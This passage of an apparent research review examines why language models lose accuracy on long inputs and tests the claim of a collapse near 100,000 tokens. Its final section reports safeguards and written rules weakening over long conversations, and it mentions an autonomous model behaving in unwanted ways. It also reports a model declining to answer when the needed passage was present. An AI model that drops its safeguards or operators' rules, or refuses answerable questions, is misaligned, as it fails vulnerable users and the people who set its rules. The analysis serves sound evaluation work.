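|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four needles | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
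| Qwen2-72B, RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |

STRING changed nothing else in the models, so their handling of long distances must have caused much of the original loss. STRING also makes all distant text seem closer, which might help for other reasons, but several other methods that alter the distances helped less. The largest gains were in retrieval. Llama-3.1-70B's score for looking up values in a long list rose from 2 to 76 percent, while its score on a maths task rose only from 41 to 46 percent. For these models, all from 2024, unfamiliar distances are about as well established as any other cause of poor retrieval.

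This explanation also comes closest to predicting a threshold. The small model with a window of 2,048 tokens had trouble with distances beyond 1,536, and Llama-3.1-8B, with a window of 128,000, got much worse beyond about 90,000. In both cases, the trouble began at roughly 70 to 75 percent of the window. Tests on models with windows of 128,000 tokens could therefore give the impression of a general limit near 100,000. If unfamiliar distances are the cause, a model trained on much longer texts should run into trouble much later.

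The masked-filler result fits this explanation better than dilution, because the mask stopped the model from attending to the filler but kept the distance. Du and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also suspect a position bias from training. But in their experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at distances of 30,000 tokens or less, well before its retrieval declined in tests by An and colleagues. Calculation may need more precise information about position than retrieval does, or the gap left by the mask may itself have lowered accuracy.

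Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues put whitespace before the evidence. This left the evidence right next to the question, so unfamiliar distances between the two can't explain the loss. Dilution could explain it, since the blank tokens did take attention. The evidence may also have been at a disadvantage because it was no longer at the start.

### Too little practice with long reasoning

A model can train on long texts without learning to connect distant parts of them, because it learns mostly by predicting the next token, and the nearby words are often enough for that. Good long texts are also scarce, as An and colleagues note, so developers often create artificial ones. If these mostly train the model to find a single sentence, it may learn to search a long input without learning to reason over it.

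This would explain why many models are better at finding facts in long inputs than at combining them. If this explanation is right, the decline should begin at different lengths for different tasks, depending on what a model was trained to do. Suitable training should also help, and there is some evidence that it does. Hunyuan-A13B got better at finding needles in the middle of its input during further training on long texts. The two models that Whitecross and Rahimi trained to quote from their context improved even on inputs more than ten times longer than their training examples. This suggests that they needed a better procedure more than they needed training on long inputs.

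Training can also change where attention goes. *FocuSFT* (2026) measured how much attention a model gave to the content of its input, as opposed to sinks and other favoured positions. The share was 13.5 percent after ordinary training on long examples and 41.4 percent after training with a method designed to counter dilution. The low share is therefore at least partly a result of training, not a fixed consequence of softmax.

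But practice doesn't always remove the loss. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiment, it restored the length of Olmo-3-7B's thinking but not its accuracy.

Commercial models have improved. On MRCR v2 at a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from a different line. But the scores don't show whether the gain came from different training tasks, more long texts in training, a change in the attention mechanism or some other difference. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on tasks that require reasoning over long inputs. Until then, too little training on such tasks remains a plausible cause of lower accuracy on long inputs.

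### Models that skip part of the input

Many designs save computation by not comparing every token with every other. With a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent part of the text, and information from further back has to pass from layer to layer. If the window is 4,096 tokens, carrying a fact across 100,000 tokens takes at least 25 layers, and carrying it across a million takes at least 245. Models usually have only dozens of layers, so a fact at the start of a million-token input could not reach the end this way, and designers have to include some layers or other mechanisms with a longer reach.

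Sparse attention selects a small part of the input and ignores the rest. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a version that scores whole documents and keeps only a shortlist before the model produces its answer. If the needed document isn't on the shortlist, the model can't use any of it for that question. Accuracy averaged over many questions would still decline gradually if the needed document missed the shortlist more often as the input grew.

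Skipping text also reduces dilution. If the needed token scores 10 points above the others, cutting a million tokens to 10,000 that include it raises its weight from 0.02 to 0.69. Sparse attention can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the tokens are selected. It is probably least reliable when a passage's importance becomes clear only after some reasoning, because the selection happens before that reasoning.

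A third approach, linear attention, compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* combines linear-attention layers with full-attention ones. Its recommended version found 95.5 percent of needles at 4,000 tokens, 92.5 percent at 32,000 and 80.9 percent at 128,000. We would expect this decline if compression loses details, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much comes from compression and how much from causes that also affect models with full attention.

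In its discussion of Kimi K3, a 2026 model with a new attention design, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that reducing computation and finding the right passage are separate problems. Linear attention reduces the computation needed to process a million-token input, but researchers have to measure separately whether the model can still use a particular sentence in that input.

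## Whether reasoning falls off near 100,000 tokens

None of the proposed causes of long-context errors gives a reason to expect very different models to start failing at about the same length. The idea that they all start failing near 100,000 tokens comes from two informal observations in mid-2025, both of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

### Where the figure comes from

The first is a comment on the forum Hacker News by a user called Workaccount2, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 18 June as the origin of the term "context rot". The user wrote that output quality drops quickly as the context grows, especially when it contains many distractions and dead ends. Even with good material, the rot would "start to become apparent around 100k tokens (with Gemini 2.5)". This is one person's impression from everyday use, with no tasks, scores or comparison with shorter sessions.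 It is also milder than the claim that grew out of it, because it says only that the decline becomes noticeable around that length, and only in one family of models.

The second comes from Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the agent around Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent finished the game in 813 hours on its first run and 406.5 hours on its second. When its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

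Google calls this observation anecdotal. The report doesn't say how often the agent repeated itself, or compare its behavior with that of the same agent given a shorter history at the same point in the game. It also describes long contexts working well. To find routes through mazes, the agent called a second copy of Gemini, which often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens. This copy found paths of up to 50 steps, or 150 in extreme cases.

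Something other than context length could explain the repetition. The software stored the agent's actions in the context and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, according to a passage from Google's report reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). A longer context therefore also held more old actions to copy. The repetition may even have made the context longer, because an agent stuck on a puzzle keeps adding failed attempts to its history.

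Agents also repeat themselves in contexts far shorter than 100,000 tokens. In *DeLoop* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29 percent of its runs on 300 agent tasks, though a run averaged only about 24,000 tokens. Shortening the history raised the loop rate to 57.3 percent when a rolling summary replaced older steps and to 65.3 percent when the software cut them off, perhaps because the model could no longer see what it had already tried. Because Qwen3-8B is a small model, these results are weak evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

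### How the rule decides the threshold

Some reported limits depend as much on a tester's definition as on the model. Suppose a model has these scores, which are invented:

| Input length in tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 98 | 95 | 90 | 84 | 75 |

The 13 tasks in RULER, the 2024 test suite, include needle searches, following chains of references, collecting information from across the input, and answering questions. RULER counts a length as effective if the model's average score is above a fixed threshold of 85.6 percent, which is what Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored at 4,000 tokens. By this rule, the invented model's effective length is 32,000 tokens.

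Under Adobe Research's rule for NoLiMa, a model's effective length is the longest input at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its own score on short inputs. Here that threshold is a score of 83.3 percent, which gives an effective length of 64,000 tokens. A threshold of half the short-input score, or 49 percent, gives at least 128,000. Three testers could therefore publish three different limits from the same measurements, even though the scores don't drop suddenly at any of them.

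The rules can also rank models differently. A model that scores 60 percent at 8,000 tokens and 55 percent at 128,000 never reaches RULER's threshold, so it has no effective length under that rule. Under Adobe's rule, its effective length is at least 128,000 tokens, twice that of the much more accurate model in the table.

RULER's early results are out of date, but they may have made a limit near 100,000 tokens seem plausible. The survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reports that GPT-4 averaged 81.2 percent at 128,000 tokens, below RULER's threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much larger window, averaged 94.4 percent.

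Another common rule is that models can use only a certain share of their window. The March survey gives 60 to 70 percent, and CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many models, gives 50 to 65 percent. Both credit the same website, Awesome Agents. Neither range is precise enough to rely on, but like the explanation based on unfamiliar distances, both imply a limit that grows with the window. For a window of a million tokens, the limit would be at least 500,000.

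### Open models at three lengths

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) has the largest set of measurements on both sides of 100,000 tokens. The study used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models. All 35 answered questions about documents at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000, and 11 at 200,000.

Roig's software generates a database of fictional facts and then writes documents from it, so the correct answers are known in advance. Some questions need a fact from one document, and others require counting, adding or connecting facts across several. A third kind is about people or details that aren't in the documents, so any specific answer is made up.

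The median loss from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8 to 28.6 percent, which Roig attributes to noise. The table shows the overall accuracy of six of the 11 models that were also tested at 200,000 tokens.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
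| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.2 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |

On average, the 11 models lost 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, about half of them after 128,000. The average decline was faster after 128,000 tokens, mostly because of the two GLM models. For the other nine, it didn't speed up. They lost an average of 13.2 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, or about 1.4 per 10,000 tokens, and 6.6 points between 128,000 and 200,000, or about 0.9 per 10,000. Three of the nine did decline faster after 128,000 tokens. Qwen3 235B, for example, went from losing about 1.1 points per 10,000 tokens to about 1.4.

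The two GLM models did collapse past 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 lost less than almost any other model up to that length, then another 26 points by 200,000. Their windows hold about 200,000 tokens, so the longest inputs nearly filled them, while the other nine models have larger windows. This fits the explanation that models handle long distances badly when training rarely covered them. It doesn't fit a limit near 100,000 tokens shared by all models, since the GLM models were still doing well at 128,000.

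GLM 4.6 got worse at more than reasoning. At 200,000 tokens it invented answers to 71.6 percent of the questions about things that weren't in the documents, up from 7.0 percent at 32,000 tokens, and it answered only about 58 percent of the single-document questions correctly, down from about 94 percent.

Qwen3 Coder 480B's results come closer to what the strong claim predicts. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 92.9 to 81.7 percent on single-document questions and from 93.1 to 60.7 percent on questions that combine documents. But the longer inputs also contained more documents, so the task itself may have got harder. For example, a question that asks for a total may require finding and adding more numbers in a larger collection.

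Roig also counted the replies that hit the output limit and found that some models got stuck writing without end. This was rare at 32,000 tokens and more common at 128,000 and 200,000. It also depended heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in 14.1 percent of its replies with no randomness, compared with 2.1 percent at the highest temperature tested. A model's settings may also affect whether an agent repeats its moves, though that is a different problem from endless text in one reply.

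The study tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and its experiments date from late 2025. Roig also designed the test himself, and nobody has replicated the results with a different test. Each score is the model's best at that length across temperature settings and hardware, so scores in ordinary use would probably be somewhat lower.

### MRCR at longer lengths

MRCR v2 (Multi-Round Coreference Resolution) is the long-context test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report. For example, a user in a very long chat might ask for many pieces of writing, including eight separate poems about rain, and at the end ask the model to repeat the fourth poem about rain. The eight requests are identical, so the model has to find them all and keep track of their order, which requires little reasoning beyond counting.

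OpenAI's scores are the most useful for finding a threshold because they cover several ranges of input length. The table's figures for the three older models come from the March survey and CodingFleet, which copied them from OpenAI's announcements.

| Model | 4,000–8,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | 128,000–256,000 | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
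| GPT-5.2 | 98.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 77.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

No model's score in the table drops sharply at 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points lower at 64,000–128,000 tokens than in the range below, then lost another 6.7 points at 128,000–256,000 and almost 22 more at 256,000–512,000. GPT-5.5 scored four points higher above 128,000 tokens than just below, though the difference may be noise. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, made no errors between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

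GPT-5.4's scores fall steeply after 256,000 tokens. Up to that length, it performed almost identically to its predecessor, GPT-5.2. According to the survey, GPT-5.2 looked better partly because its window ended at 256,000 tokens, so it couldn't be tested on longer inputs. A graph that stops at the end of a model's window can therefore hide a decline that a larger window would reveal.

Google reports an average for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and a separate score at exactly one million. The figures below come from its Gemini 2.5 report and Google DeepMind's model cards, including *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The Claude scores are second-hand, from allthings.how.

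| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | At 256,000 | At 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0 | – | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | – | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 | – | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2 | 32.2 |

Two scores can't show where Gemini 3.1 Pro's decline begins or how steep it is, though CodingFleet describes the model as strong up to 128,000 tokens before it "collapses". CodingFleet also mislabels the average for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens as the score for inputs between 128,000 and 256,000. The average includes short, easy inputs, so the score at exactly 128,000 could be well below 84.9, and the model may have declined steadily the whole way.

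Published long-context scores for the newest models are incomplete. OpenAI's comparison for GPT-6 Astra leaves the long-context results for Claude and Gemini blank, including those for Claude Fable 5.1. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card omits the million-token score that the 3.6 card included. This section also lacks comparable figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Astra's scores therefore show what one leading model can do, according to its developer, but not how common that ability is.

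### How far to trust the comparisons

In early 2026, models with the same million-token window scored very differently at that length. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists 78.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 65.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.6 for GPT-5.4, 25.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The range is too wide to be an artefact of the testing, but the exact figures vary by source. Anthropic reported 76 percent for Opus 4.6 at launch.

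Settings can change a score by more than ten points. The March survey found three figures for GPT-5.2 on inputs of around 256,000 tokens. OpenAI reported 77.0 percent for the range from 128,000 to 256,000 and 70.0 percent overall, while an independent site reported 63.9 percent, a result cited by Anthropic. Google now calls its version of the test GDM-MRCR, another reason to be careful when comparing its scores with OpenAI's.

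The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is harder to explain. The newer model was better at coding, scoring 87.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 80.8 for Opus 4.6. But it scored more than 30 points lower on MRCR at 256,000 tokens and more than 45 points lower at a million. According to CodingFleet, Anthropic attributes the drop to a deliberate change that makes Opus 4.7 decline to answer when information is missing, rather than invent something.

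That account is second-hand and can't be the whole explanation. In MRCR the requested passage is always in the input, so a model that declines to answer on the grounds that the passage is missing has failed to find it. A more cautious model might still lose points by refusing to guess. If so, most of its lost points should come from refusals rather than from repeating the wrong passage, but the published scores don't separate the two. Either way, we can't assume that each new model will use long contexts better than the last.

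### Following links with GraphWalks

GraphWalks is closer to a test of reasoning. It fills the context with a list of one-way links between named points, which the model must follow to answer questions. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. In one kind of question, the model must name the parents of D, the points that link directly to it. It can find them, B and C, by searching for every link that ends in D.

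The other kind of question asks which points a search reaches after a given number of steps. From A, the first step reaches B and C, and the second reaches D. The model can't look for the links in the second step until it has finished the first, and an early error carries through to the end. OpenAI calls these BFS questions, for breadth-first search.

At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 percent on parents questions and 45.4 percent on BFS, according to CodingFleet. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1 percent on parents questions and about 40 percent on BFS, according to the March survey. Both models had done well at finding similar passages in a million tokens, but they got more than half of the multi-step BFS questions wrong.

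These results fit the idea that reasoning suffers more than retrieval, but they don't show whether the loss starts near 100,000 tokens. To find out, we would need scores for the same models on equally deep questions at shorter lengths. The secondary sources are also unreliable here. The March survey gives GPT-5.2 a parents score of 72.0 percent at a million tokens, but elsewhere lists the model's window as 256,000 tokens.

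### Tests with long documents

On LongBench Pro, a set of tasks about long documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro (the model that played Pokémon) scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, according to the March survey. If its reasoning had failed soon after 100,000 tokens, we would expect a much lower score at 256,000. But the score combines many kinds of task, so a decline on the hardest ones might not show in it.

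The same model's results at a million tokens depended heavily on the test. In Google's own report, its score fell from 87.0 to 69.8 percent on LOFT, a demanding retrieval test, and from 58.0 to 16.4 percent on MRCR. The first figure in each pair is again an average over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Judged by MRCR alone, the model would seem nearly useless at a million tokens, but its LOFT score suggests that it could still find most of what it needed.

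Long documents remain difficult for newer models in independent tests. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models must combine information from long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurers review. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 41.7 percent of the time.

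Most of the failures seem to be omissions. The highest score for completeness was 64.8 percent, while the highest for accuracy was 98.9 percent. A reviewer who relied on such an answer would rarely be misinformed but might well miss a diagnosis. Artificial Analysis doesn't split these results by length, and the records would be hard to summarise even if they were short. Its general long-document test, AA-LCR, uses inputs of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so it doesn't test whether reasoning fails beyond that length.

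### Deep reasoning in shorter inputs

Reasoning can also fail completely at lengths well below 100,000 tokens. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim presented a test called ProloNg in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The test uses Prolog, a programming language for stating facts and rules and drawing conclusions from them.

For example, a problem might include the facts that Ana manages Ben and Ben manages Caro, and the rule that people are senior to anyone they manage and to anyone those people are senior to. The model has to apply the rule twice to conclude that Ana is senior to Caro. The number of times it has to apply the rule is the depth of the problem, which increases with a longer chain of managers.

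Alnegheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models from five families on ProloNg, whose hardest problems have a depth of 22 and a length of about 62,000 tokens. As the depth grew, every model eventually did no better than chance, and most failed beyond a depth of 10. These failures occurred on inputs that would fit in half of a 128,000-token window.

The number of steps is a more natural explanation than length for the failures on the deepest problems, which are 62,000 tokens long, especially since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at long chains of family relations in inputs of less than 10,000 tokens. But ProloNg doesn't rule out an effect of length, because its hardest problems are also very long. A tester could separate the two effects by adding irrelevant facts to the shallow problems until they are also 62,000 tokens long. If the models still solve those, depth is the main obstacle.

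The same confusion can arise in everyday use. A session with 150,000 tokens of context usually involves a more complicated task than one with 15,000. If a model does worse in the longer session, the user notices the length, because the software displays it, but can't measure how much harder the task is.

### How a small loss can look like a collapse

A gradual decline can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a 50-step task succeeds with probability $p^{50}$. Lowering $p$ from 99 to 97 percent cuts the task's success rate from 61 to 22 percent.

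Suppose that an agent's success rate on each step falls slowly as its context grows, again with invented numbers:

| Context length in tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one step (percent) | 99.5 | 99 | 97 |
| Success on all 50 steps (percent) | 78 | 61 | 22 |

A test of single steps would show a loss of two points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, which many testers would dismiss as noise. A user would find that the agent usually finishes its tasks at 64,000 tokens and usually fails at 128,000, and might conclude that it stops reasoning at about 100,000. But the context length at which the agent becomes unreliable depends on the number of steps. With only ten steps, it would still succeed 74 percent of the time at 128,000 tokens.

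The steps in a real task aren't independent. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and correct its mistake, which makes it more reliable than the formula suggests, but one wrong assumption can also ruin every later step. The calculation is a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows why a loss of one or two points on a short question may matter a lot in long tasks. It may also help explain why some agents fail between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens when testers pad their tasks with irrelevant text.

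### A slope with some steep drops

The available measurements don't support a general collapse near 100,000 tokens. All but one of the models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens lost accuracy between those lengths. Roig also tested 11 of them at 200,000 tokens. The two GLM models collapsed between 128,000 and 200,000, but the other nine on average declined no faster than before. OpenAI's models showed no sudden loss of accuracy on MRCR as inputs grew past 128,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, where the question and the needed passage share few words, most models had lost much of their accuracy by 32,000 tokens.

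Steep drops do occur in individual models. GLM 4.6 collapsed somewhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 declined rapidly beyond 256,000. These lengths differ too much to reflect a universal limit. The drops seem to depend on how each model was designed and trained, which would also explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4 with a context window of about the same size.

The evidence is much better for retrieval than for reasoning. MRCR requires little reasoning, the GraphWalks scores given above are all for a million tokens, and Roig's questions about several documents may get harder as the collection grows. Current models may still fail at some kinds of reasoning near 100,000 tokens without these results showing it.

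A better experiment would use the same reasoning problems at every length, with a fixed number of steps and filler that doesn't resemble the evidence. It would need closely spaced lengths, such as 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000 and 150,000 tokens, because results at only 32,000 and 128,000 can't show whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly. It would also check at each length whether the model can find the necessary facts.

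The test would need about 290 separate problems at each length to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Fewer may be enough if every length uses the same problems, but 50 would probably be too few.

The experiment should also include models with different window sizes. If accuracy drops near 100,000 tokens in models with 128,000-token windows but near 700,000 in models with million-token windows, the cause is probably how developers extend and train the window. If the million-token models also drop near 100,000 on the same problems, while still finding the facts, the strong claim would be right.

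## How rules and refusals hold up as the context grows

The tests described so far score answers to questions. Safety also depends on whether, after a long stretch of ordinary work, a model still follows the operator's written rules and refuses what its developer trained it to refuse. These safeguards may fail for different reasons. A written rule is a passage in the context, so anything that makes passages harder to use could weaken it. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so later text can't make it harder to find, but it may still weaken in conversations much longer than those used in training.

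### What OpenAI has reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI published this after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises.

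OpenAI did not say how often the failures happen or after how many messages or tokens they start. Its example is a long conversation with one user, so the user's persistence or the model's own earlier replies could matter as much as the amount of text.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Without a matching figure for short conversations, this doesn't show whether length still affects reliability.

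OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for recognizing risk that emerges over time through subtle or changing cues. This is a different problem, because the model has to combine evidence of danger from across a long conversation.

OpenAI has also described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. This is a reason to test models over long runs, but it isn't evidence that a full context caused the behaviour, because long autonomous runs differ from short tests in many other ways.

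### A test of eight rules

Researchers noticed that much older models followed written instructions less closely as conversations went on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, an effect that became known as instruction drift.

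*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) examines which rules weaken as the context grows. The study included 4,416 trials with 12 models, run in the spring of 2026. In each trial, the model helps a software team find out why a web application has failed. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file with three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points.

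After turn 5, the user mostly asks the model to continue. To test the model, the user requests a detailed report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checks the report against all eight rules. Each combination of model, version and turn has about 30 trials.

The study has three versions. The first has only the three tools the task needs. The second adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third, which only two models received, adds descriptions of 20 monitoring tools with no cloud or security content.

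In Gamage's best-known result, which comes from the version without extra tools, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 22 of 30 reports (73 percent) at turn 5 but in 10 of 30 (33 percent) at turn 16. It included the incident number in every report.

Gamage recorded each rule's results for only four of the models. The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule at turn 5 and turn 25, without extra tools.

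| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
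| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the prohibitions held. Compliance fell sharply only for the ban on bullet points in Mistral and Qwen, and the ban on code blocks in Mistral. A model writing an incident report is much more likely to use lists and quoted commands than the word "however", so how strongly a rule goes against the model's habits may matter more than whether it is a prohibition. Gemma broke no rules in 178 trials without extra tools. In 185 trials with them, it broke only the bullet-point rule, twice.

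For the other eight models, Gamage gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Without extra tools, that share rose between turns 5 and 25 in five of them, most steeply in Claude 3 Haiku (from 23 to 70 percent) and Llama 3.3 70B (from 3 to 47 percent). GPT-4.1's share peaked at 33 percent at turn 20 but ended lower than it began. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so its share could not rise.

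### Whether prohibitions fail more than requirements

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and reports a statistically significant difference between them in three of the four models. But the test used can come out significant whichever kind of rule fails more often. This is how often each kind failed, averaged over all the turns tested, with and without the cloud tools:

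| Model | Requirements broken (percent) | Prohibitions broken (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.3 | 17.3 |
| Nemotron 120B | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22.6 | 17.5 |

These averages come from the study's rule-by-rule tables. In Nemotron and Qwen, the requirements failed more often. Recalculating the test from the same tables reproduces the published values for all three models, so the significant difference for Nemotron and Qwen is in the opposite direction from the claim.

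A separate test measures whether the gap widens as the conversation goes on. In Mistral it does, but the p-value is 0.04, which is far weaker evidence than the p-value below 10⁻³³ that Gamage quotes for the overall difference. In Nemotron the gap also shifts in the predicted direction, but largely because the model got much better at meeting requirements after turn 5. The claimed asymmetry is therefore clear in only one model, and even there it comes mostly from two of the five prohibitions.

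### More text or more turns

Gamage attributes the decay to diluted attention, but couldn't measure attention through the companies' interfaces and calls the mechanism a hypothesis. The contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, so if this explanation is right, written rules can weaken long before 100,000.

The extra tools allow a partial check. If the amount of text were the main cause, 10,000 more tokens should lower obedience at every turn. These are the percentages of reports without bullet points:

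| Model and version | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, cloud tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B, cloud tools | 43 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, cloud tools | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

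The extra text lowered obedience in Nemotron and Qwen. In Mistral, it made no clear difference after turn 5, although obedience kept falling. When Gamage pooled the data from all the models, the number of tokens predicted failures and the turn number added almost nothing, but this pooled result doesn't describe Mistral. Tool descriptions normally come before the conversation, so they probably didn't put extra distance between the policy file and the report.

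The third version suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its amount. The cloud tools raised the share of reports that broke a rule by about 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama. The monitoring tools, whose descriptions were somewhat longer, accounted for 38 percent of that effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. By turn 25, neither model's reports broke rules more often with the cloud tools than without them.

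### The model's own earlier replies

Each extra turn also adds one of the model's own replies to the context, which may explain part of the result. By turn 25, a model that has always begun with "STATUS:" has more than 20 examples to copy. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, since a reply without bullets looks like any other plain text. But once the model has used bullets, they stay in the context as an example of the wrong behaviour. In Gamage's script, the user also keeps asking what to focus on next, which encourages a list.

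Gamage accepts that the experiment can't separate copying from dilution, but argues that copying can't be the full explanation because some requirements were unreliable at first. That argument is weak, because copying would tend to preserve whatever the model did early on, good or bad. Qwen added the audit tag in fewer than half of its reports at turn 5 and never improved.

Editing the earlier replies would be a more direct test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in which users gave the details of a task over several turns. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write its final answer again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

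Replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder word raised scores by an average of 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match each original reply's length. The gain therefore came from removing what the model had said, not from shortening the context.

The effect varied a great deal between conversations. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the full task in one message. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result, but most individual replacements did not change the result.

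They measured task results, not whether models followed rules, but the same edit would work on Gamage's conversations. If the model keeps meeting requirements by copying its earlier replies, it should start to leave out the incident number once those replies are made neutral. The edit should also make the model follow the ban on bullet points more often if its earlier slips are what lead it to break prohibitions more over time.

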